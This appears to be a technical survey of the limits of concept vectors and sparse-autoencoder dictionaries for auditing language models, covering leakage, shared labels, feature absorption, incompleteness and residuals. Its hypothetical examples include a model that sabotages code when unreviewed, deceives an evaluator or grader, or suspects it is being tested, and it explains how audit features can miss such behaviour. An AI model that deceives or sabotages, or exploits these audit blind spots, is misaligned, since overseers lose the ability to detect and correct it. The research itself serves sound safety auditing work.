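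A wrong feature description is easier to repair in one respect, because nobody has to retrain the model and a better description may be enough. But it is harder to notice. Havasi and colleagues could detect leakage because their models performed worse when given the correct concepts. A wrong description doesn't affect the model's performance, because the model never receives the description.

The distinction becomes less sharp when an auditor ablates or steers a feature, because this changes the model's activations along the feature's whole direction, including whatever the description leaves out. If the deadline feature also carries information about the user's anger, suppressing the feature suppresses that information too, and the auditor may attribute the effect to the deadline. Anthropic raised the same worry about its own steering of Sonnet 4.5.

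#### Whether to expect it

The parity result considerably weakens the main reason to hope that dictionaries avoid leakage, which is that they have no task loss. The network that produced the "is 4" and "is 5" scores had no task loss either, but its scores leaked because they were graded. Feature activations are also graded, since they are linear scores cut off at zero. When a feature is active, its strength indicates how far the model's activation vector $a$ lies from the feature's boundary, as in Mahinpei and colleagues' account.

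The cut-off does reduce leakage, because an inactive feature shows only which side of the boundary the vector is on, and nearly all of a dictionary's features are inactive on any one token. A soft bottleneck has no cut-off, so all its scores vary from one input to the next.

On the other hand, an autoencoder has to rebuild the activation vector from its features, so training pushes the feature activations to preserve, together, as much of the vector's information as possible. A few words per feature are very unlikely to convey all of that information. Some of what the words leave out must be in the exact activation strengths, and the only open question is how much of it is in the features an auditor cares about and is relevant to the behaviour she is investigating.

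### Features that share a description

A description can be true of a feature and still leave most of it out. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how often different features get the same description. The study reanalysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project, drawn from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The researchers had used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

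He measured how far a label goes towards identifying a feature. Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.50$ bits. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits, and the average over all $N$ features is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}.$$

Labels therefore supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, and the remaining uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

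The annotators' notes show what the labels left out. Of the features labeled "plural nouns", one was active in algebra, others in scientific text, and some made the model more likely to write "are" or "were". When two features share a label but are active on different text, the label doesn't convey that difference. The annotators wrote notes for only 70 of the 722 features, and 39 of those notes contained a hedge such as "mostly" or "except".

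The usual detection score can't reveal this because it doesn't test whether the same description would fit another feature equally well. McCann proposes testing this with pairs of features that often fire together. A judge would see one passage that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and try to tell which is which from the first feature's description. If the description fit both features equally well, the judge would do no better than chance. McCann estimates that this test costs about 32 times as much as ordinary scoring, and he hasn't yet run it.

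The 82.1% figure probably overstates the problem for an audit. It pools two models and many layers, and similar features in different layers may reasonably get the same name. More than half of the reused labels appeared in at least two layers, whereas Anthropic's audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each used a dictionary for a single layer. Judging by its most common labels, the collection is also heavily weighted towards grammar, so its features are more alike than a random sample would be. But labels were also reused within single layers, where ten features had the label "she" and nine had "he". McCann expects descriptions written by language models to repeat each other even more. That is a guess, and the opposite could well be true, because a model can easily write a whole sentence, while these annotators averaged three words.

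When several features share a label, a presence claim such as "the fictional-content feature grew" may be true of one of them while the others stayed the same or shrank. This kind of collision is more dangerous for an absence claim. If a dictionary has ten features that anyone would call "deception" and an auditor checks only one, she learns little about the other nine from finding it inactive. She can guard against this by searching for every feature with a similar description and reporting on all of them.

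### Interference between features

Because directions in a crowded dictionary overlap, a feature's activation can also reflect other features, much as one bottleneck score can reveal another concept. Researchers usually measure this interference by the angle between directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle is not enough, because an overlap has no effect if the two features are never active together. They define the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

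$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}.$$

The overlap $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. (This $I$ is not mutual information.)

The quantity comes from the squared length of the rebuilt vector. If two directions of length 1 have an overlap of 0.3 and the features have activations of 4 and 5, the squared length is

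$$4^2 + 5^2 + 2 \times 0.3 \times 4 \times 5 = 53.$$

Of this squared length, 41 belongs to the features individually and 12 to the pair jointly. Costa and Tolooshams trained several types of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and 40 active at a time. In the standard design, where the encoder and decoder have separate weights, the absolute values of the joint terms added up to roughly 40–50% of the total squared length. Positive and negative terms partly cancelled, leaving 15–25%. So a large part of what a dictionary rebuilds doesn't belong to any single feature.

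The same experiments are more reassuring about detecting individual features. Feature $j$ changes the reading of feature $i$ by its activation times $w_i \cdot d_j$, the dot product of feature $i$'s encoder weights and feature $j$'s decoder direction. If this product were 0.1 and feature $j$ had an activation of 10, it would add 1 to the reading of feature $i$. If feature $i$ were a "fictional content" feature with an activation of 2, half of that activation would then come from feature $j$, which might represent machine-generated text. In the standard autoencoders, however, $w_i \cdot d_j$ was close to zero for pairs that were often active together. Training had let the decoder directions overlap while keeping the encoder's readings fairly separate.

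Costa and Tolooshams caution that their measure doesn't show whether features are interpretable or causal, or how they affect behaviour. Some overlap may be meaningful, since related concepts plausibly have related directions. Still, their results suggest that reading a feature is safer than editing it. If an auditor ablates a feature with an activation of 4 whose direction overlaps another's by 0.3, she also reduces the model's activations along that other direction by 1.2. This side effect changes a concept that her description doesn't mention, and it is largest for features that tend to appear together, which she would most like to tell apart.

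## Incompleteness: what a concept set or dictionary leaves out

A set of concepts can have accurate names and no leakage and still leave out something the model relies on. In a bottleneck model, such gaps also make leakage more likely. In an audit, they are most dangerous when the auditor claims that something is absent from the model, because a feature missing from the dictionary can never fire.

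### The completeness score

TCAV and similar methods measure how much each concept matters to an answer. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a whole set of concepts is enough to reproduce a network's answers.

Their completeness score starts from a set of concept vectors at one layer. For each input $x$, an analyst takes the dot product of the activations $a(x)$ with each vector and replaces low values with zero, since a low value shows only that the concept isn't there. After rescaling, these are the concept scores $v(x)$. The analyst then tries to recover the answer from the scores alone. A mapping $g$ turns them back into a full set of activations, and the rest of the network, $h$, processes those as usual. The completeness score is

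$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \Pr\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big] - r}{\Pr\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(a(x))\big] - r}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $h_{y'}$ is the network's score for label $y'$. The probability in the numerator is the best accuracy any $g$ can achieve from the concept scores. The probability in the denominator is the accuracy of the unmodified network, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If a network answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and 80% of the time when it has only the concept scores, its completeness is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.75$.

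Nobody can try every possible $g$, so Yeh and colleagues trained a small network with 500 hidden units to serve as $g$. If a better $g$ exists, their estimate is too low. They left $h$ unchanged, so the score applies to the network they wanted to explain.

One experiment used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The method searched for four directions that gave high completeness, each with closest matches in the text that resembled one another. The four reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy. Phrases near one direction often contained "worst" and "awful", and those near another often contained "excellent" and "perfectly". To check that the network used these directions, the researchers added five matching phrases to the end of every test review. The average prediction score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with phrases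 for the "awful" direction and rose to 0.678 with phrases for the "excellent" one.

This is about the easiest case for completeness, because the network only has to classify reviews as favourable or not. A language model chooses among many thousands of possible next tokens, and four directions would capture little of that choice. The score also counts correct labels, so a concept set could score well even if it is right on different inputs from the network. Graded concept scores can leak information beyond what the concepts' names describe, so a high score doesn't show that the names are sufficient. Yeh and colleagues note that a set can be complete without making sense to people.

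### Why important concepts may not be sufficient

An analyst could find ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still be unable to predict the network's output from them. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. A model outputs "yes" if an odd number of $m$ independent concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so the completeness of that set is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

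An importance measure can also miss a concept that is needed to predict a model's answers. With two concepts, this model answers "yes" when exactly one is present, so predicting its answer requires knowing both. A smooth formula for the answer is $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$. Its derivative with respect to $c_1$ is $1 - 2c_2$, which is positive when the other concept is absent and negative when it is present. These cases are equally common among the "yes" inputs, so the TCAV score for $c_1$ is 0.5, and the method's significance test discards concepts with that score.

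Real models probably contain few functions this awkward, but behaviour that depends on a combination of conditions is easy to imagine. Suppose a model sabotages code only when its context contains evidence that nobody will review the code and that the code will be deployed. An auditor finds a feature for the lack of review, suppresses it, and the sabotage stops. She now has good evidence that the feature helps cause the sabotage. But if she then uses the feature to detect sabotage, she will raise false alarms on every unreviewed draft that won't be deployed, and she still won't know about the deployment condition.

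### Reconstruction error as a measure of completeness

A sparse dictionary comes with its own version of $g$. Its decoder turns feature activations $z$ into a rebuilt activation vector $\hat{a}$, and researchers usually report one of two things about the result. Reconstruction error measures how far $\hat{a}$ is from $a$, often as the share of variance left unexplained. Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when $\hat{a}$ replaces $a$:

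$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $L$ is the model's average prediction loss. Like the completeness score, this sets a crude baseline to 0 and the original model to 1.

A dictionary's score depends on the choice of baseline. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some studies replace the activations with zeros and others with their average, so their scores aren't comparable. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activations and 2.2 with the rebuilt ones. If zeros raise the loss to 10, the dictionary recovers 97.5% of the increase. If averages raise it only to 4, the same dictionary recovers 90%.

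Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved that reconstruction error limits how incomplete a dictionary can be. They define incompleteness as the smallest error with which any function $q$ could recover the model's output $h(a)$ from the features. Measuring all errors as root mean squares over some distribution of inputs, they show that

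$$\inf_q \mathrm{RMSE}\big(h(a),\, q(z)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{RMSE}\big(h(a),\, h(\hat{a})\big) \;\le\; L \cdot \mathrm{RMSE}(a, \hat{a}).$$

One inequality holds because decoding the features and running the rest of the model is one possible choice of $q$, so the best choice does at least as well. The other assumes that $h$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that changing the activations by some distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance. The result holds however the dictionary was trained. A perfect reconstruction implies perfect completeness even without the Lipschitz assumption.

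Kůr and colleagues tested the bound on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five ways of finding concepts. The bound always held, but just before the final layer the actual output error was only about a quarter of it, and slightly earlier in the network about a tenth. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the rest of the network. Fitting new functions $q$ reduced the output error by at most about 9%, so the dictionary's own decoder was already close to the best they could find.

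These tests involved only the end of a network, but audit dictionaries are applied in the middle of a language model, with dozens of layers after them. Multiplying the bounds for all those layers gives a valid $L$, but probably one so large that the guarantee is useless.

The share of variance a dictionary explains can also be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a language model's vector for a concept into two parts. The first part lay along a few directions to which the model's output was especially sensitive, and typically held 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest, which held over 90% of the variance, it appeared in 5%. The result comes from a proprietary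 model, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. The experiment doesn't show that dictionaries miss the influential part, but a dictionary that did miss it could still explain more than 90% of the variance in such a vector.

### Why a good average does not support an absence claim

Reconstruction error, loss recovered and the bound above are all averages over inputs, but an auditor's claim that a concept is absent is usually about a few particular transcripts.

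Here is an invented example. A model needs some concept, such as a plan to deceive an evaluator, on 100 of every million tokens, and the dictionary has no feature for it. Suppose that a measure gives each token a score from 0 to 1. Even if the dictionary fails completely on those 100 tokens, the average falls by at most

$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. Nobody would notice this in a dictionary like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, which left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. A root mean square gives large errors more weight, but not enough to help much. An output error of 10 on those tokens and none elsewhere comes to $\sqrt{0.0001 \times 10^2} = 0.1$.

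An autoencoder's training loss is also an average, so learning a rare feature barely reduces it. Using the same dictionary entry for a common feature can reduce it more.

#### A test with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations built from known features, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by summing about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. They measured recovery by comparing every true direction with the closest one in the dictionary.

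In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active features for every input, recovered 43% of the true features. The other three, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered 7–9%. BatchTopK fixes the number of active features only on average over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU gives each feature its own activation threshold, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together. All four mainly recovered the most common features and missed the rare ones.

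| Type of autoencoder | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The feature frequencies help explain how such a poor dictionary can reconstruct so well. With the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features should account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarer half for only about 0.7%. An autoencoder could miss that entire half with very little loss in reconstruction quality.

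When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them. The other three dictionaries recovered almost none, though they still explained roughly 70% of the variance. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

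The test may be harder than real life. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions, while the dictionaries that the same researchers trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B had one for every 7 to 29. Real features also don't point in random directions. But TopK's result with equal frequencies shows that recovery was possible at this level of crowding, so crowding can't fully explain the other failures. The pattern also agrees with Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory, in which dictionaries learn more common features first.

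Explaining 71% of the variance was compatible with recovering either 8% or 43% of the features, and it was impossible to tell which from the reconstruction score. This limitation carries over to language models, though the exact percentages probably don't.

### Feature absorption

Even if a dictionary has a feature for the right concept, the feature may not activate when the concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified one cause, called feature absorption, which affects concepts that form a hierarchy, such as "starts with S" and the word "short".

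Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and "short" by a direction $t$, each of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation vector on the word "short" is $s + t$. A dictionary with the features $s$ and $t$ reconstructs this vector exactly with both features active, and the sparsity penalty is 2. But the dictionary could instead learn $s + t$ as its direction for "short" and switch off the "starts with S" feature on that word. The reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty falls to the length of $s + t$, about 1.41. Nothing changes on other words starting with S. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that stays off on "short", just as it favoured dictionary Q over dictionary P earlier.

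Chanin and colleagues first showed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's unit for the more general feature did not fire whenever the more specific feature was present.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A different feature, which responded to variants of "short", fired instead. Ablating that feature greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter, and no other feature had a comparable effect. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction,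 ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is convincing evidence that the "short" feature had absorbed the first-letter information.

To measure how common absorption is, they collected words whose first letter a linear classifier could read from the activations but for which none of that letter's main features fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if a single other feature had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed at least slightly in the letter's direction. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates reached about 35% and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries.

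The absorption rates depend on thresholds set by hand and come from a single spelling task. Chanin and colleagues think the rates are underestimates, because the method ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature fires only weakly. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated the number of false positives.

Absorption is a problem for auditors because it removes special cases from a general feature. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deception and a specific one for misleading a grader. The general feature could fire on fraud, bluffing and white lies but not when the model misleads its grader. The specific feature would still fire, so the information isn't lost. But someone who read its top passages might describe it as "exam grading", so a search for "deception" would miss it. Comparing directions may not find it either. The "short"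 feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, and made up for it by firing about five times as strongly as the main feature.

### Features that miss similar texts

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption more broadly, as any failure of a general feature to fire on some part of a more specific concept, whether or not another feature fires in its place. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it. Their measure requires neither a replacement feature nor a hierarchy of concepts.

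The language model GPT-4.1-mini was given fifteen passages that activated a feature and wrote ten new ones of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The test didn't use feature descriptions, so an inaccurate description couldn't lower the score.

In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well, but some with excellent descriptions did not. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the language model had written unsuitable passages, the researchers had people rate 62 that had failed to activate a feature, without telling them where the passages came from. The raters found 79% of these indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate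 the feature. Most of the failures were therefore due to the features rather than the passages.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. In the earlier calculation about a silent deception feature, a sensitivity of 0.86 would reduce a suspicion of 10% to about 1.5%. But an auditor can't assume that this average applies to a deception feature, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide fifteen examples in 2 million tokens, as well as features that often stopped firing on shortened passages. In the largest dictionaries, these exclusions removed 79% of the features, and a feature for something as unusual as deceiving an evaluator could easily be among them.

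Sensitivity is also measured on new passages modeled on the texts a feature already responds to, and those texts may cover only part of the concept. If all of a deception feature's examples come from novels about swindlers, the new passages will be about swindlers too. The feature could then get a perfect sensitivity score even if it never fires when the model itself deceives someone.

### Concepts with the wrong shape

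A feature in a standard autoencoder fires when $w_i \cdot a + b_i$ is above zero, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Some concepts can't be isolated by a single boundary. Suppose a model represents mild, moderate and severe risk as the values 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction. Any boundary that puts 2 on the active side also puts 1 or 3 there, so no single feature can detect only moderate risk, although two features together could identify it.

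Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every type of autoencoder assumes something about how concepts are arranged. Standard and JumpReLU autoencoders assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK autoencoders assume that concepts differ in angle and that all need the same number of dimensions.

The tests used artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, the standard and JumpReLU autoencoders had features that detected an easily separated cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. For a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest, none of their features scored above 0.5. In a second test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK autoencoder explained at least 80% of the variance in a cluster only when the number of active features exceeded the cluster's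 dimensions. If that number is set to suit low-dimensional concepts, the autoencoder will therefore reconstruct high-dimensional ones badly.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an alternative called SpaDE. Its features respond to how close an activation vector is to a learned prototype, and they compete with one another, so a feature can cover a limited region instead of everything beyond a boundary. SpaDE had a feature with a perfect score for both two-dimensional clusters. It also had the best features for the ten kinds of object in a set of photographs. But these concepts were mutually exclusive, whereas a language model can represent a test, a deadline and an angry user at once. The researchers don't recommend SpaDE for every purpose, and note that it also makes an assumption about the shape of concepts.

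#### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts vary continuously, and models seem to arrange their values along curves or surfaces called manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports such manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours. Moving the activations gradually from one value to the next changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these manifolds.

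A dictionary can represent a curve compactly, using a few features that are active along its whole length and whose strengths give the position on it. It can also divide the curve into pieces and assign a feature to each. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder and analysed only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. Rebuilding each curve took considerably more features than the number of dimensions it occupied, because many partly redundant features covered overlapping stretches. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to the final digit and fired once a decade, while others responded to the decade.

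So the dictionaries kept most of the information but spread it across features. This affects audits if a concept such as suspicion of being tested comes in degrees. A feature described as "this is a test" might cover only strong suspicion, with other features covering milder forms. Finding that feature inactive would then rule out only strong suspicion, and suppressing it would leave the milder forms in place. Nobody has shown that evaluation awareness is spread across features in this way, but it seems at least as likely to come in degrees as political bias, which Bhalla and colleagues found spread over a group of features.

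They found that group by looking for features whose firing depended on one another. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if not. They fitted the model

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i u_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\, s_i s_j,$$

in which $p(s)$ is the probability of a pattern of active and inactive features, $u_i$ reflects how often feature $i$ fires, and $K_{ij}$ reflects how strongly features $i$ and $j$ encourage or exclude each other. Features with strong links in either direction probably belong together. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the features' directions worked much less well. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method an unreliable workaround, since many features respond to more than one thing.

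### The unexplained residual

The residual, $e = a - \hat{a}$, is the part of an activation $a$ that is missing from the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{a}$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied residuals in three language models, using about 247,000 activation vectors, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the residual vector, depending on the dictionary, and 70–95% of the variation in its size. Random noise could not be predicted this way, so the dictionaries were failing systematically.

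Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones. If an auditor's transcripts are of a kind that smaller dictionaries reconstruct poorly, a larger dictionary will probably reconstruct them poorly too.

Engels and colleagues also studied the part of the residual that the linear formula couldn't predict. At the middle layers they examined, this part stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features didn't change. Autoencoders trained on it gave worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. Leaving it out still raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. Its contents may be dense, with many small components active at once, in which case a method that looks for a few strong components would be unsuited to finding them.

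The residual also matters when researchers trace how a model reaches an answer. Ameisen and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, used a related type of dictionary with 10 million features on an 18-layer model. They found that 39% of the paths from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through the residual. If an audit uses such a trace to claim that a model did not use a concept, the claim covers only the other 61%.

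An auditor can at least compute $e$ exactly for every token, because she has both $a$ and $\hat{a}$. She could report the residual on the transcripts her claim is about instead of an average over ordinary text. If the dictionary misses half of the variance on the tokens where a model wrote a suspicious query, inactive deception features are only weak evidence against deception. A small residual is more reassuring, although Gurnee and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to rely on it completely.

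### How far the remedies help

Making dictionaries larger does reduce reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variance followed

$$0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317},$$

where $m$ is the number of features. This gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. Another sixteenfold increase would bring it only to about 20%. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues stress that nobody has proved it to be irreducible, least of all for other methods.

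Larger dictionaries find things that smaller ones miss. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the smaller one's error by about 10%. The added features were unlike any the smaller dictionary already had. In models trained on board games, where answers can be checked against the state of the board, dictionaries with 8,192 features identified board properties better than those with 4,096, even though both sizes scored about the same on the usual measures.

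But the additional features aren't always real. Makelov and colleagues created data with only two true features, and a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower training loss on it than the best dictionary of two. Larger dictionaries also make some of the other gaps worse. In the SAEBench comparison, increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features increased absorption in every type of autoencoder except Matryoshka.

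Matryoshka autoencoders resist absorption because the smallest of their nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Its general features therefore have to cover special cases even when a larger dictionary has specific features for them. But the autoencoders' sensitivity still fell as they grew, and they were among the types that recovered only 7–9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' realistic test. Very small dictionaries, by contrast, tend to merge concepts that often occur together.

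Engels and colleagues tried two ways to shrink the unpredictable part of the residual. Searching for better feature activations after training, instead of using the encoder's, reduced it very slightly. Using the output of dictionaries from earlier layers reduced it more, which suggests that some of what one layer's dictionary misses is available elsewhere in the model.

If rarity is the main problem, it might help to train a dictionary on text where the concept is common. A concept on 100 of every million tokens in ordinary text might appear on 100,000 of every million in a collection of transcripts about deception, so ignoring it would add a thousand times as much to the training loss. Korznikov and colleagues' results with equally frequent features give this idea some support, but only for TopK dictionaries, since the other three types recovered almost nothing even without rare features.

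Targeting also requires an auditor to know what she is looking for and to have examples of it. With examples, she could instead train a simple classifier on the model's activations, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionaries had no advantage over such classifiers. For deception that no one has yet caught, her examples would have to come from fiction, role-play or models trained to deceive, and she would be assuming that the model represents real deception the same way.

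## Dependence on probe data, training data and random seed

A concept-based explanation depends on data as well as on the model. For a concept vector this is the probe dataset, while for a sparse dictionary it includes the text used to train the dictionary, the text used to describe its features and the transcripts being audited. The explanation also depends on the random seed used in training. If an equally reasonable choice of data or seed would have produced a different explanation, the explanation partly reflects that choice.

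### One classifier and two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network twice, changing only the probe dataset, from ADE20k (19,733 images) to Pascal (10,103 images). The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "corn field". Both datasets have labels for objects and their parts, and both belong to the collection that researchers in this area use most.

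The first step was a simple regression that predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts in a picture, using as few concepts as possible. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Someone who saw only the ADE20k explanation would probably trust the network, but the Pascal one alone might make them think it had learned nonsense.

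Network dissection, which names neurons by their overlap with labelled image regions, had the same problem. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from ADE20k and Pascal (the paper's appendix counts 69). Neuron 239, for example, became "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 passed the method's threshold for both names, which suggests that few of them respond to both things. Some names were also weak. Neuron 384 became "washer" with an overlap of 0.043, just above the threshold of 0.04, and "bicycle" with an overlap of 0.201.

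For concept vectors, the researchers used 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the images. The vectors classified their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Random directions in a layer with 512 activations typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04, so the two vectors were barely more alike than random directions.

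Two nearly perpendicular directions can both detect a concept if the activations are redundant. Suppose that in a set of photographs two activations always rise and fall together, and both are high when a dog is in view. A classifier that uses only the first activation has the vector $(1, 0)$, and one that uses only the second has $(0, 1)$. The classifiers are equally accurate, but the cosine between their vectors is 0. In other photographs the two activations may not rise and fall together, and then at least one of the classifiers will make mistakes. The directional derivatives along the two vectors can also differ, so TCAV could indicate that dogs matter to an answer with one vector and that they don't with the other.

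The two datasets differ a lot. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k shows the whole room. To see how much this mismatch matters, Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the network's final layer with one trained on the probe images to reproduce the original answers. The new layer could use all the activations, whether or not they matched a named concept, but it agreed with the original on only 63.7% of Pascal images and 75.7% of ADE20k images. Agreement was 89.3% for a bottleneck model for birds, using photographs from the same source as its training data.

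They therefore recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but acknowledge that few datasets with concept labels exist. This advice is even harder to follow in audits of language models, because the inputs of most interest are unusual.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Explaining the prediction "bathroom" by the concept "shower" suggests that the network detects a shower and uses it to classify the room as a bathroom. If so, showers should be at least as easy to recognise as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a standard image network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable.

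The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. Bathrooms scored 43.3%. Another method explained them using five concepts, all of which scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept among its top five that scored lower than the scene itself.

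The comparison is slightly uneven because the scene scores come from a network trained to recognise scenes, while the concept scores come from simple classifiers added to a network trained for something else. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried activations from a scene network and found no significant difference, which partly answers this objection.

The result makes it unlikely that the network first determines whether there is a shower and then bases its prediction on the answer. Showers could still matter, because the network might use weaker visual traces of one, such as tiles or a rail, that aren't enough to identify it. An earlier layer might also represent small objects that the final activations no longer distinguish. Conversely, a network may ignore a concept that is easy to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore call learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

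An auditor can also use this check. If a classifier trained on labelled examples can't detect a concept at the layer where a dictionary operates, she should be suspicious of a feature named after that concept.

### Layers, negative examples and correlated concepts

A concept vector also depends on choices unrelated to which pictures show the concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied several of these choices, partly with artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, where they knew which concepts determined each class.

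One choice is the layer. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns activations at one layer into activations at a later one. A concept vector $v_1$ at the earlier layer and a vector $v_2$ at the later one have the same effect if, for every input,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2.$$

Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires $f$ to be linear, possibly with an added part that repeats every time the activations move by $v_1$. Real networks are very unlikely to meet that condition. In practice, a concept's vectors at neighbouring layers had more similar effects than random vectors did, but their effects were not equivalent.

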